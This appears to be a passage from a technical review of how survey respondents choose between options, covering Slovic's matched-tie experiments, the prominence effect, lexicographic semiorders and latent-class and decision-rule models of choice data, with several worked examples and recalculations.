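Showing fewer attributes is the simplest way to reduce non-attendance, but it may leave out something that matters in the real decision. Spinks and Mortimer recommend using eye-tracking in survey pilots to find the point where adding realistic detail becomes self-defeating.

Jonker and colleagues have studied two ways to change the questions without removing any attributes. Attribute overlap gives the options the same level on some attributes in each question. Colour coding uses colours to help respondents see how the levels differ.

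The step count gives a reason to combine matching attribute levels with colour coding. A weighted sum for two options with eight attributes takes 63 steps. If three attributes are the same for both options, a respondent can leave them out without losing anything, which reduces the count to 39. But to notice that they are the same, the respondent has to read and compare three pairs of levels, which takes nine steps and brings the total to 48. If colours make the differences obvious at a glance, the respondent can avoid most of those nine steps. Some of the people Veldwijk and colleagues interviewed already read only the attributes that differed between the options.

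With overlap, some attributes are the same in every option, so researchers can't learn from that question how much people care about them. If each question holds three of eight attributes constant, each attribute varies in five-eighths of the questions on average. A survey would then need 16 questions to compare every attribute as often as ten questions without overlap. The longer survey could tire respondents, but the extra questions might be unnecessary if better attention makes up for having fewer comparisons.

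Overlap can also hide a lexicographic rule. Someone who puts quality first will choose by price whenever the options have the same quality, and a model that assumes fixed weights may make it look as if they trade price against quality. Testing whether they do also requires survey questions where the option with better quality costs more.

Visual aids don't guarantee attention either. The traffic-light logo in Spinks and Mortimer's survey was supposed to highlight the key information about a medicine, but 16% of participants didn't look at it in one question and 23% didn't in the other question where it appeared. The logo was an extra item on an already crowded label. Colouring the existing levels would avoid adding another item, but if red marks the worse level and green the better one, respondents might count the colours instead of judging how much each difference matters to them.

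## When options are nearly equal, does one attribute decide?

People who weigh every attribute can still find the options about equal. They might then pick at random, as the noise hypothesis predicts, or let the more important attribute decide. The psychologist Paul Slovic tested this in four experiments, described in *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives* (1974), by asking people to make options equally attractive to them and then choose between them.

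### Ties that people made themselves

In one experiment, 101 students at the University of Oregon were given ten pairs of options, with each option described by two attributes. For a pair of gift packages, a student might see $20 in cash and an $18 coupon book next to $10 in cash and a coupon book with no value listed, and had to fill in the value that would make the two packages equally attractive. Psychologists call this task matching. Later in the same session, the students chose one option from each pair they had matched, and a week later they chose again.

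If two options have the same utility V, the logit formula gives each a share of exp(μV)/(2·exp(μV)) = 1/2, whatever the scale μ. Matched pairs are therefore the most direct test of the noise hypothesis at a near tie, because the prediction doesn't depend on how noisy people are. Matching errors don't matter as long as they favour each option equally often.

In 78% of choices, the students picked the option that was better on the attribute they considered more important. The figure ranged from 64% for athletes described by chin-ups and sit-ups to 88% for the gift packages, and it tended to be higher when one attribute mattered much more than the other. A logit model with a scale of 1 produces a 78% share only if the options differ in utility by about 1.27, but the students had just called them equal.

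About 80% of the answers stayed the same a week later. Only 66% would have stayed the same if every student had had a 78% chance of following the more important attribute each time. Some students must have followed it more reliably than others, unless they remembered their first answers. They also rated the importance of the attributes only after making their first choices, so they may have adjusted the ratings to fit those choices.

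Another of Slovic's experiments reduces both problems. At the University of Michigan, 41 students matched two baseball players on batting average and home runs, and two teams on their records against the first- and last-place teams. Three weeks later, and again a week after that, they ranked sets of four players and sets of four teams that included the matched pairs. Slovic decided in advance which attribute was more important, and 12 of 14 people in a separate survey agreed with his choice for the players.

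| How students ranked the matched pair | Expected from coin tosses | Players | Teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better on the more important attribute ranked higher both times | 10.25 | 22 | 26 |
| One ranking each way | 20.5 | 13 | 10 |
| Better on the less important attribute ranked higher both times | 10.25 | 6 | 5 |

Slovic concludes that people want a reason they can easily explain to themselves and others, such as "it was better on what matters most." Deciding by one attribute saves little effort when there are only two, so the effort-accuracy account explains less here than it does for long questions.

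### Was the matching wrong?

The test depends on the options being tied. Suppose a student values a dollar of coupons at 50 cents in cash. A package with $20 in cash and an $18 coupon book is then worth $29 to her, and a package with $10 in cash would need a $38 coupon book to match it. But if she treats a coupon dollar as worth 70 cents while matching, she will fill in about $32, which makes the second package worth only $26 to her. When she later takes the package with more cash, she is choosing the one she values more.

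Slovic varied which of the four numbers was missing. This helps cancel some biases, such as a habit of staying too close to the numbers already shown, but it doesn't cancel this one. If the second package had $10 in cash and $38 in coupons, and the cash amount in the first was missing, the same student should fill in $20 but would fill in $24, so the package with more cash would again be better.

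Slovic recognised that people might give the more important attribute too little weight when matching, and tried two ways to avoid this problem. In the first, 14 students who smoked drew curves through bundles of money and cigarettes that they found equally attractive. A bundle they accepted could become part of their pay, which gave them a reason to draw carefully. Slovic excluded five students because their curves depended heavily on the bundle they started from. When the other nine chose between points on their own curves, five significantly favoured the bundles with more money and one significantly favoured those with more cigarettes. Of the other three, one kept choosing a particular bundle and two showed no consistent preference.

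The second way was to tell people that the options were equal, without any matching. Slovic asked 11 people at his research institute to imagine hiring one of two typists. Typist A was faster, typist B produced better-looking work, and the instructions said that these advantages exactly offset each other. Ten people chose B. Some of their explanations suggested that they hadn't accepted the tie, so Slovic interviewed six more employees and corrected them when they tried to redefine the problem. Five chose B, and the sixth declined to choose and suggested tossing a coin.

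The interviews show how hard it is to make someone accept that two options are tied. One employee inferred that B must be more intelligent, and then that B would bring more imagination to the job. When the interviewer ruled this out, the employee still preferred B, reasoning that readers see the finished page, not how long it took. The employee may have been breaking a tie or may never have believed the options were tied.

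### The prominence effect

People also favour the more important attribute when the options are not matched. They give it more weight when choosing between options than when adjusting one option to match the other in value. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) made this pattern known as the prominence effect.

One of their problems compared two road-safety programmes. Programme X would leave 500 casualties a year and cost $55 million, while programme Y would leave 570 and cost $12 million. About two-thirds of people chose X. Other people saw the same problem without the cost of X, and filled in the cost that would make the programmes equally good. Only about 4% gave a figure that implied they would choose X at $55 million. Programme X costs an extra $43 million to prevent 70 more casualties, or about $614,000 each, which most people were willing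 to pay when they chose between the programmes but hardly anyone was when they filled in the cost.

*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extends the comparison to other ways of expressing a preference between options that differ on two attributes, such as price and quality. People favoured the option that was better on the more important attribute most often when they chose or said how strongly they preferred one option, less often when they rated the options, and least often when they matched them or put a money value on them. These results support the idea that tasks with a qualitative answer encourage qualitative reasoning, such as asking which option is better on the more important attribute, while tasks that require a number make people think about exchange rates between the attributes.

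This explanation accounts for the difference between the tasks but doesn't establish which one shows what people really value. If choices do, people undervalue the more important attribute when they match, and they didn't value the options Slovic treated as tied equally. In later experiments on choices between aid projects, people whose matching answers put less value on the more important attribute were more likely to choose the project that was better on it, with correlations of −0.34 and −0.20. When choosing, they may have been partly correcting errors in their matching. But these correlations are based on differences between people, so they can't show whether the average answer was biased.

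Even if choices are the biased measure, the prominence effect doesn't show that people switch rules because a choice is hard. They might give extra weight to the important attribute in every choice. Slovic leaves open whether the need for a justification matters broadly or only when nothing else settles the decision. To find out, researchers would have to compare the attributes' relative weights in near ties and in clearer choices. In the traffic problem, people gave the prominent attribute extra weight even though matching responses suggest that most people did not consider the options close to equal.

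### When other reasons are available

The more important attribute also loses some of its influence when the choice set offers another easy reason to choose. *Prominence versus Dominance* (Evangelidis and Levav, 2013) reports seven experiments in which adding a decoy that was clearly better or worse than one of the main options could make people less likely to choose the option that was best on the more important attribute.

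Suppose option A has higher quality, option B is cheaper, and quality matters more. If we add C, which costs the same as B but has lower quality, B dominates C. A shopper who looks first for an option that dominates another now has a reason to pick B, even though neither A nor B has changed. Evangelidis and Levav also found that people kept looking for dominance when it couldn't distinguish between the options they were considering. They could moderate the effect by prompting people to think about which attribute mattered more, or by changing the order in which people evaluated the options.

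Evangelidis's *Preference Construction under Prominence* (2015) reports that the prominent attribute similarly loses influence when the set contains a compromise option, one that is intermediate on both attributes. People also rely less on the prominent attribute when they don't trust its values. When allocating disaster aid, they considered the number of survivors more important, but the amount they allocated depended on the number of deaths, which they saw as more reliable.

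Slovic's result applies best to a choice between two options described by two attributes with clear values. In a survey question with three or more options, people may choose for a different reason, so it is unsafe to assume that the most important attribute decides every near tie.

### When small differences count as ties

Under the lexicographic rule, people choose the option that is better on the most important attribute, even if its advantage is tiny. In 1969 Amos Tversky described a variant, the lexicographic semiorder, in which people ignore differences below some threshold and go on to the next attribute.

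Suppose a shopper cares most about quality, but treats quality differences of less than 1 point as ties and then buys the cheaper product.

| Product | Quality | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7.0 | $10 |
| B | 7.6 | $13 |
| C | 8.2 | $16 |

A and B differ by 0.6 on quality, which is below the threshold, so the shopper chooses A because it is cheaper. B and C also differ by 0.6, so the shopper chooses B for the same reason. But A and C differ by 1.2, which is above the threshold, so the shopper chooses C for its higher quality. The shopper therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of fixed values can produce this cycle, because A would have to be worth both more and less than C.

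If a point of quality is worth $5, all three products are equally good value, and a weighted sum predicts an even split in every pair. The shopper is completely predictable, but a logit model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons would also assign the products equal values and make the choices look random, because each product wins one comparison and loses the other. A reward model would have the same problem, because it is trained on human comparisons to give each AI output a single score. Asking about the same pair twice would show whether a person was choosing at random, because someone who was would give the same answer only half the time.

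A cycle in the combined answers of many people is weaker evidence, because it can appear even when every individual is consistent. If a third of people rank the products A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A.

The semiorder also predicts that the less important attribute can settle a near tie. In Slovic's pairs, the options differed noticeably on the important attribute, such as $10 against $20 in cash. If the packages had contained $19 and $20 in cash, with coupons adjusted to keep the packages equal in value, someone who ignores small differences would have chosen based on the coupons. The size of the differences on each attribute may therefore matter as much as how close the options are in total value.

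### Respondents who always use one attribute

Survey designers often create near ties on purpose, because they get more information from them. In a logit model with a scale of 1, an answer to a question with two options provides information about the weight of attribute k in proportion to

P(1 − P)·(x_Ak − x_Bk)²

where P is the probability of choosing A. The first part is largest when P is 50%, and the second part grows with the difference between the options. The conflicted pair from earlier, in which A is better by 1 on quality and worse by 1.8 on price, gives about 0.25 for the weight on quality. The easy near tie, in which A is better by only 0.1 on quality, gives 0.0025, or a hundredth as much. A statistically efficient survey therefore tends to favour the conflicted near ties that people find hard.

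Jonker and colleagues warn that greater statistical efficiency typically makes questions more complex and encourages people to use simplifying rules. A survey about end-of-life care tested this by giving the same 525 people two sets of questions. The first had eight highly efficient questions, which used only the best and worst levels of seven attributes. The second had four less efficient questions with intermediate levels, which people could answer without trading off every attribute.

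In the efficient set, 60% of respondents gave answers that fitted a single attribute on all eight questions, and most of them always chose the cheapest care plan. Chance can't explain this, because someone answering at random would produce such a pattern at most about 5% of the time. There are 256 ways to answer eight two-option questions, and at most 14 of them fit a single attribute, given seven attributes with two possible directions each.

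A third of these respondents, 20% of the whole sample, broke their rule at least once in the less efficient set. They seem to have changed rules, going by one attribute when the questions were hard and weighing several when they were easier, though two other explanations also fit.

One explanation is that these respondents always weighed every attribute and cared a lot about cost. Suppose the difference between the cheapest and most expensive plan is worth 10 units of utility to someone, and the difference between the worst and best level of each of the other six attributes is worth 1.5. In the efficient set, this person always chooses the cheapest plan, because the other six attributes together are worth at most 9. But if cost has four evenly spaced levels, two plans at neighbouring levels differ by only 3.3 units on cost. If the more expensive plan has the best level of three other attributes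 and the cheaper one has the worst, that adds 4.5 units, so the same person chooses the more expensive plan. They appear to have changed their decision rule even though their weights are the same.

The other explanation is noise. If people break their usual pattern by mistake in 10% of questions, 34% will do so at least once in four questions, almost exactly the survey's proportion. However, only 43% of such people would have got through the first eight questions without a mistake, so the respondents who did were probably more consistent than average. Noise may explain some of the switching but is unlikely to explain all of it.

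The remaining 40% of the sample followed one attribute in both sets. They might have used a lexicographic rule, or the other attributes might have varied too little to outweigh the one they cared about most. For example, someone who would pay $5,000 for better care will still look lexicographic, choosing the cheaper plan every time, if the price difference is never less than $6,000.

Smaller price differences would help to separate people who follow a rule of choosing the cheapest plan from people who care strongly about price. Someone who still picks a plan that is $1 cheaper but much worse in every other way either follows the rule or cares about almost nothing but money. Without such questions, an analyst who removes respondents as irrational because they always chose the cheapest plan risks removing the people with the strongest preferences.

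In the end-of-life survey, the estimated weights were also smaller in the efficient set, which suggests weaker preferences or more noise. A single survey can therefore show signs of both added noise and simpler rules. Which one an analyst sees may depend on whether they pool everyone's answers or model each person's separately.

### Making an easy choice harder

People sometimes complicate a choice instead of simplifying it. Schrift, Netzer and Kivetz (2011) argue in *Complicating Choice* that people want a decision to take about as much effort as they expected. If it is harder than expected, they exaggerate the difference between the options. If an important decision seems too easy, they play down the difference.

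In their first study, 225 students chose between two medical practices and divided 100 points among three attributes (evening and weekend hours, a short wait for an appointment, and home visits). Some divided the points before seeing the practices, some after seeing them but before choosing, and some after choosing. In the easy version, the first practice had better hours and a shorter wait, and the second offered only home visits. The average weights in a pretest were 48, 41 and 11, which put the first practice ahead by 48 + 41 − 11 = 78 points. In the hard version, the second practice had both the shorter wait and the home visits, so it led by only 4 points on these weights, although the gap was usually larger for individual students.

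Students who hadn't yet seen the hard pair gave weights that implied an average gap of 28.1 points, compared with 39.6 for those about to choose. In the easy version, the gap shrank from 78.2 to 65.4 because the weight on home visits rose from 10.8 to 17.3. After the choice, that weight was 13.6, not significantly different from the original 10.8.

The weights didn't change among students who saw the practices but had no choice to make. They should have changed for these students too if seeing the options had simply taught people that home visits must be valuable. Schrift and colleagues also asked students to choose between MP3 players, telling them the survey would take either one minute or three. Students who expected three minutes raised the weight on the weaker player's only advantage from 10.9 to 20.9, while those who expected one minute showed no significant change. The effect also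 disappeared with a hard-to-read typeface, which fits the idea that people add difficulty only when there isn't enough already.

The result for hard choices supports Slovic's conclusion in a different way. People could break a near tie without ignoring an attribute by adjusting the weights until one option is clearly ahead. An analyst who assumed fixed weights would then find choices between close options less noisy than expected. The changes in easy choices would make those choices look noisier. Together, these effects could produce the pattern Swait and Adamowicz found for orange juice, where the estimated noise was lowest when the options were closest to equally likely to be chosen. However, the weights were self-reported, and by different students at each stage, so the study doesn't show that any individual's weights changed.

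Complicating an easy choice usually didn't change the outcome. In the first study, every student with the easy pair still chose the better practice. Schrift and colleagues got a different result by adding a third option. They offered students three jobs:

| Job | Commute | Salary | Team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 15 minutes | 8% above average | 6 people |
| B | 75 minutes | average | 3 people |
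| C | 45 minutes | 10% above average | 3 people |

When students saw all three jobs at once, 13% chose C. When they first prepared to make an easy choice between A and B, and only then learned about C, 58.3% chose C. Schrift and colleagues think that these students had convinced themselves that a small team, B's only advantage, was important, and then saw that C had it too. When students learned about C late but it had a larger team of six, only 17.3% chose it, so learning about C late doesn't explain the result on its own.

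But only 70 students took part, and the percentages mean that about 3 people chose C in the first group and 14 in the second. Larger samples later failed to support some experiments on deferral, and those experiments had more participants than this one.

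## How do latent-class models detect a change of strategy?

Slovic asked people to create ties, and Schrift and colleagues asked them to report their own weights, but most data sets contain only the questions and the answers. Researchers can use a latent-class model to try to infer decision rules from these alone. In the model, every choice comes from one of several unobserved groups, called classes, each with its own weights on the attributes. If the share of choices in classes that use few attributes rises as questions get harder, people may be changing how they decide.

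### From entropy to a class

Swait and Adamowicz built a model of this kind for their orange-juice survey. Inside each class s it is an ordinary logit model, with weights β_s that apply only to that class:

P(i | s) = exp(β_s·x_i) / Σ exp(β_s·x_j)

The model then needs a way to link classes to difficulty. Swait and Adamowicz use a selection score:

Y = α_1·H + α_2·H² + α_3·ψ + α_4·ψ² + α_5·H·ψ + ν

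H is the entropy of the current question, and ψ is the total entropy of the questions the respondent has already answered. The squared terms allow an effect to weaken or reverse as entropy rises. H·ψ allows tired respondents to react more strongly to a hard question. ν is a random term.

Calculating the entropy H requires choice probabilities, which the researchers don't know before they fit the model. Swait and Adamowicz therefore assume that all attributes matter equally and that people prefer lower prices and higher quality. When they replaced these assumptions with estimated weights in two data sets, the log-likelihood improved by only 0.1% and 0.2%. But H measures how close the options are under the researchers' weights. For example, a question with only one unsweetened juice is easy for someone who never buys sweetened juice, even if H is high.

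Cut-offs τ_1 and τ_2 divide the range of the score into three intervals, one per class. If Ȳ is the score without its random part and G(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the probabilities of the classes are

W_1 = G(τ_1 + Ȳ)
W_2 = G(τ_2 + Ȳ) − G(τ_1 + Ȳ)
W_3 = 1 − G(τ_2 + Ȳ)

The equation in the 1997 paper has −Ȳ instead of the +Ȳ used here. With the minus sign, the share of class 1 would fall from 73% to 61% as the entropy of a first question rises from 0.6 to 1.0. The paper's text and graphs show the share rising, which requires the plus sign.

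Finally, the model averages over the classes to get the probability that a respondent picks option i:

P(i) = W_1·P(i | 1) + W_2·P(i | 2) + W_3·P(i | 3)

### How many classes?

The 280 shoppers could have made 4,480 choices, but missing answers reduced this to 3,942. Swait and Adamowicz fitted models with one to four classes and compared them by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is 2K − 2L for a model with K parameters and a log-likelihood of L. A lower AIC is better, so an extra parameter is worth including only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1.

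Three classes gave the lowest AIC, but this result depends on the criterion. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces 2K with K·ln N, where N is the number of observations, so it penalises extra parameters more heavily. The following comparison is calculated from the AIC values.

| Classes | Parameters | AIC | BIC, counting 3,942 choices | BIC, counting 280 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
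| 1 | 20 | 7,472.8 | 7,598 | 7,546 |
| 2 | 45 | 7,385.4 | 7,668 | 7,549 |
| 3 | 66 | 7,289.6 | 7,704 | 7,530 |
| 4 | 87 | 7,301.8 | 7,848 | 7,618 |

The BIC favours a single class, which would mean no change of strategy, if each choice counts as an observation, but it favours three classes by a modest margin if each person does. The model treats the choices as separate observations, because it draws a new class for every question. Swait and Adamowicz report that the consistent AIC also favours three classes, but the formula they print for it has a much lighter penalty than the usual version.

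The evidence is stronger for the entropy terms than for the number of classes. In the three-class model, the coefficients on H and H² are −3.479 and 3.052, which are 4.6 and 3.9 standard errors from zero. The paper doesn't compare this model with one whose three classes have constant size, so it doesn't show how much entropy improves the fit.

### What happens as questions get harder

Each class has 20 weights. Four are constants for the brands (McCain's, Minute Maid, Old South and generic), and the other 16 are weights on grade, sweetness, package size and price, with a separate set for each brand.

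Swait and Adamowicz describe class 1 as people who simplify by brand, because its largest weights are on the brands and on sweetness. In class 2, the attribute class, only four weights are statistically significant: package size for Minute Maid, and sweetness, package size and price for the generic brand. They call class 3 compensatory, because several attributes have significant weights for every brand.

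The estimates imply these shares for a respondent's first question:

| Entropy of the question | Brand class | Attribute class | Compensatory class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (one option is certain) | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 27% | 16% | 57% |
| 1.0 | 39% | 17% | 43% |
| 1.10 (maximum for three options) | 47% | 17% | 36% |
| 1.39 (maximum for four options) | 74% | 11% | 15% |

Between 0.6 and 1.0, the compensatory class shrinks from 57% to 43% and the brand class grows from 27% to 39%. Swait and Adamowicz interpret this as a move towards simpler rules.

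A shift between classes can change choices in a way that noise can't. Suppose a question offers two juices, and 99% of the brand class, 50% of the attribute class and 40% of the compensatory class choose the unsweetened one. Its overall share rises from 58% at an entropy of 0.6 to 65% at 1.0, whereas extra noise would have moved it towards 50%.

The rest of the table fits less well with the idea that difficulty makes people simplify. The brand class makes up half of respondents when the question is trivially easy, and is smallest at an entropy of 0.57. Perhaps people don't bother to weigh everything when one option is obviously best, work harder on moderately difficult questions, and give up on very difficult ones. Swait and Adamowicz cite a 1987 proposal by Keller and Staelin that the effectiveness of decisions rises and then falls in this way. But the average question in the survey had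 an entropy of about 1, so the estimates for very easy questions may depend on few answers.

The brand class exceeds 50% only when entropy is above 1.14, which is impossible with three options. The option to buy nothing appeared in every four-option question and in none of the three-option questions. The apparent response to near ties could therefore partly be a response to that option.

The effect of earlier questions also reverses. For a question with an entropy of 1, the brand class grows from 39% at the start of the survey to 55% at a cumulative entropy of 8, about halfway through, then falls to 41% by a cumulative entropy of 14, near the end. Swait and Adamowicz graph this relationship only up to 8, and describe respondents as starting with a compensatory strategy and ending with a simple one. Their estimates support that description only for the first half of the survey. However, a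 squared term makes a curve fall as steeply as it rose, so the effect may only have levelled off.

### Are the classes really strategies?

The names of the classes depend on which weights are statistically significant. This can mislead, because an insignificant weight may be close to zero or may just be imprecisely estimated. In the attribute class, the constant for Minute Maid is 8.2, but its standard error must be more than 160. Old South's constant and all four of its attribute weights are just as poorly estimated, so people in this class might love Old South, hate it or ignore it. The class accounts for about one choice in six, or around 650 choices, which isn't much for estimating 20 weights.

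Counting significant weights also doesn't clearly separate the compensatory class from the brand class. The brand class has more significant weights at the 10% level, which Swait and Adamowicz use for their graphs (16 versus 14), but fewer at the 5% level (11 versus 14).

The size of the weights suggests a different description of the brand class. Sweetness is coded as +1 for sweetened juice and −1 for unsweetened, so a brand's constant is the value of a juice halfway between the two, which nobody was offered. Adding the sweetness weight for sweetened juice, or subtracting it for unsweetened, gives the value of the juices people saw, relative to buying nothing and with the other attributes held at their midpoints.

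| Juice | Brand class: unsweetened | Brand class: sweetened | Compensatory class: unsweetened | Compensatory class: sweetened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McCain's | 0.4 | −6.2 | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| Minute Maid | 1.0 | −10.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Old South | 0.9 | −11.3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Generic | 1.3 | −11.9 | −3.9 | −2.0 |

People in the brand class hardly distinguish between brands of unsweetened juice, and value the generic one most. They seem to refuse sweetened juice. Brands matter much more in the compensatory class, where unsweetened generic juice is worth 4.5 less than unsweetened McCain's. Swait and Adamowicz suggest that people facing complex questions may accept only juice that is unsweetened and not generic. The table supports the first condition but not the second.

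Refusing sweetened juice could still be a simplifying rule. In the brand class, an unsweetened Minute Maid of the worse grade, at the higher price and in the less attractive package, has a value of −1.2. A sweetened one with the better grade, price and package has a value of −8.2. A weighted sum can therefore produce the choices of someone who screens out sweetened juice before looking at anything else, as well as those of someone who considers everything and can't stand sweetened juice.

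If this were only a matter of taste, the class should be about the same size in easy and hard questions, because every respondent answered questions of varying difficulty. That is the best argument for Swait and Adamowicz's interpretation. But their model draws a class separately for each question, without using the fact that one person gave up to 16 answers, so it can't show whether anyone who accepted sweetened juice in an easy question rejected it in a hard one. Swait and Adamowicz acknowledge that their results suggest switching between strategies but don't directly support it. The low point at 0.57 is also close to the entropy of 0.54 at which their other model estimated the most noise, so both models may reflect the same pattern in the answers.

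The journal version, Swait and Adamowicz (2001), *The Influence of Task Complexity on Consumer Choice*, describes the approach as strategy selection "within a maintained compensatory framework". According to its abstract, the model reflects changes in aggregate preferences as questions become more complex. This is a more modest claim than saying that individuals adopt noncompensatory rules. *Complexity effects in choice experiments-based models*, a later study of the predictive performance of choice experiments, found that complexity and decision time affect the amount of error as well as people's decision strategy and utilities.

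### Classes that follow different rules

Instead of inferring a rule from a set of weights, researchers can write a different rule into each class. Hess, Stathopoulos and Daly (2011), in *Allowing for heterogeneous decision rules in discrete choice models*, did this with three travel surveys. Their model calculates how likely each rule is to produce a person's whole sequence of answers, and then averages over the rules:

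P(answers) = Σ π_m·P(answers | rule m)

where π_m is the share of people who use rule m.

In one survey, 1,676 Danish drivers chose eight times between two car trips that differed only in time and cost. About 14% always took the cheaper trip and 6% always took the faster one. Hess and colleagues added a class for each pattern to their model. Each class gives a respondent's answers a probability of 1 if all eight fit its rule and 0 otherwise. They compared this model with one where people weigh time against cost but differ in their weights.

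| Model | Log-likelihood | Always-cheapest class | Always-fastest class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same weights for everyone | −8,926 | none | none |
| Same weights, with lexicographic classes | −8,030 | 13.3% | 5.8% |
| Weights differ between people | −7,361 | none | none |
| Weights differ, with lexicographic classes | −7,350 | 6.9% | 2.6% |

Adding the lexicographic classes improves the log-likelihood by 896 points if everyone else has the same weights, but by only 10 if weights can differ. Letting the weights differ also shrinks the two classes by about half. Many people who seemed to follow a rule could instead care a lot about money or time.

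Hess and colleagues point out that the remaining shares depend on the assumed distribution of weights. They used a lognormal distribution, whose long tail can accommodate people with extreme preferences. But including even the small remaining classes reduces the average value of an hour's travel time from 89 to 71 Danish kroner among people who trade time against money, because the model no longer needs extreme weights to explain those who never trade.

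Hess and colleagues tested elimination by aspects with 996 British rail travellers, who each chose eight times among three tickets that differed in travel time, fare, seat reservation, wifi and flexibility. In the elimination class, the probability that a person considers an attribute first is its weight divided by the sum of all five weights. The same rule applies to the remaining four attributes for second place, and so on. Each person keeps the same order for all eight choices.

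Every ticket has a time and a fare, so Hess and colleagues tried four rules for deciding which tickets fail on them. The rule that fitted best eliminates every ticket except the fastest or the cheapest. With that rule, the elimination class made up 28.7% of travellers when the model gave everyone else the same weights, but only 11.9% when it let those weights differ. With the other three rules, the class disappeared.

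The smaller class also differs between the two models. Fare has an estimated 33% chance of coming first in the model with uniform weights and a 73% chance in the model with varying weights. If fare comes first, every ticket but the cheapest is eliminated, so most of the smaller class may just be people who buy the cheapest ticket. The estimated weights for this class are imprecise, though.

### Avoiding regret

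A class can also consist of people who try to minimise regret. In the version Hess and colleagues used, the regret from choosing option i is

R_i = max over j of Σ_k max{0, β_k(x_jk − x_ik)}

To calculate the regret of choosing option i, the model compares i with each alternative, adds up only the alternative's advantages, and takes the largest total. A logit formula then gives options with less regret a higher probability of being chosen.

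For two options, this rule gives the same probabilities as an ordinary logit model. In the conflicted pair from earlier, choosing A means giving up B's price advantage of 1.8, and choosing B means giving up A's quality advantage of 2. The difference in regret is 0.2, the same as the difference in utility, so A's share is 55% under both.

The rules predict different choices when there is a third option. Suppose C is halfway between A and B on both attributes. Compared with C, A is better by 1 on quality and B is better by 0.9 on price, so the regret from choosing C is only 1.

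| Option | Utility | Logit share | Regret | Share when minimising regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0 | 37% | 1.8 | 25% |
| B | 1.8 | 30% | 2.0 | 20% |
| C | 1.9 | 33% | 1.0 | 55% |

Hess and colleagues fitted the regret rule to 3,680 choices by British rail and bus commuters, who saw three options at a time. The regret class made up 39% of people when everyone in the other class had the same weights, and 32% when their weights could differ. Letting the weights differ weakened the evidence for the regret class much less than for the elimination class, and adding the regret class still improved the log-likelihood by 181 points.

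It is less clear who belongs to the regret class. In the model with uniform weights, this class had a weight of −14.3 on the logarithm of the fare, and Hess and colleagues suggest that it partly consisted of people who cared a lot about cost. When weights in the other class could vary, the fare weight in the regret class shrank to −1.4. A class can therefore keep most of its size while its apparent preferences change greatly. Hess and colleagues say they can't be certain that the processes in their models exist in the data.

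In all of these models, each person uses one rule throughout the survey, and the share of people using each rule doesn't depend on how hard a question is. The models can suggest that people differ in how they decide, but not that hard questions change how they decide. *A discrete choice modeling framework of heterogenous decision rules* (Kazagli and de Lapparent, 2023) also allows for people who never trade one attribute against another.

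### Good enough on enough attributes

Consumers may also reject products that fail to meet some standard. The strictest rule, called conjunctive, requires a product to be acceptable on every attribute. The most lenient, called disjunctive, requires it to be acceptable on at least one. Jedidi and Kohli (2005), in *Probabilistic Subset-Conjunctive Models for Heterogeneous Consumers*, also allow intermediate rules, where a product passes if it is acceptable on at least t of its m attributes. They estimate these rules separately for each latent class.

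Consumers in the model can be unsure what is acceptable. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of accepting a battery's price, an 80% chance of accepting its life and a 50% chance of accepting its recharging time. If all three must be acceptable, the battery passes with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%. If two are enough, it passes 85% of the time, and if one is enough, 99%.

Jedidi and Kohli applied the model to choices between personal computers and to the judgments of 175 battery buyers, who each judged 32 possible products. It predicted as well as linear models, but no better. Jedidi and Kohli explain that a linear model can reproduce the judgments of someone who applies such a rule without error. The two kinds of model can still forecast different market shares, so the choice between them matters even when they fit equally well.

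### Choosing how to choose

Swait and Adamowicz linked classes to difficulty but gave every class the same kind of formula, whereas Hess and colleagues used different rules without linking them to difficulty. Adamowicz and Swait (2010), in *Integrating Routine, Variety Seeking and Compensatory Choice in a Utility Maximizing Framework*, combine different rules with a link to difficulty, using records of supermarket purchases. In their model, shoppers first decide how to choose and then choose. They can buy the same product as last time, pick at random from the other products, or evaluate all the products on their attributes and prices.

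Adamowicz and Swait fitted the model to purchases of two food products. Promotions and advertising made shoppers more likely to abandon their routine, either to evaluate all the options or to try something different. The number of products on offer and the time since the last purchase also affected which strategy they used. The model performed much better than models in which buying a product once makes it more attractive the next time.

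As Adamowicz and Swait recognise, a shopper with stable tastes will keep buying the same thing if prices and products don't change. Routine can be told apart from stable tastes only when something changes and the shopper doesn't respond. Across 25 types of product, people bought exactly the same item twice in a row at most 55% of the time, so routine can't explain most purchases. New information and promotion were the main reasons shoppers moved between strategies, and neither is the same as a near tie between options.

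### A toolbox of rules for lotteries

In *Testing Models of Complexity Aversion*, Georgalos and Nabil (2025) compared simple rules with utility models that already allow for complexity. They used data from an earlier experiment by Moffatt, Sitzia and Zizzo, in which 80 people made 27 choices between lotteries, then faced the same choices again in a different order.

All the lotteries had an average payout of 107, and one option paid 107 for certain. One simple lottery paid 80 with probability 40%, 100 with probability 30% and 150 with probability 30%. Moffatt and colleagues created complex lotteries by playing a simple one twice and paying the average of the results. The complex version of this lottery had six possible payouts, from 80 to 150, and half the variance of the simple one. Very complex lotteries used 27 combinations of outcomes.

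Georgalos and Nabil fitted three utility models. The first starts with the average payout and subtracts penalties for variance and complexity. The second assumes that people treat the outcomes as closer to equally likely than they are. The third is prospect theory with a penalty for the number of outcomes.

Against these they set toolbox models, in which a person draws one of several rules at random for each choice. The probability of choosing lottery A is

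P(A) = Σ β_j·P(A | rule j)

where β_j is the probability of using rule j. A person follows the rule they have drawn with probability 1 − ε and makes a mistake with probability ε. Suppose someone uses the rule "pick the lottery with the highest minimum payout" 60% of the time and "pick the lottery with the highest maximum payout" 40% of the time, with a 10% chance of a mistake. Offered the sure 107 or the simple lottery, they take the sure payout with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%.

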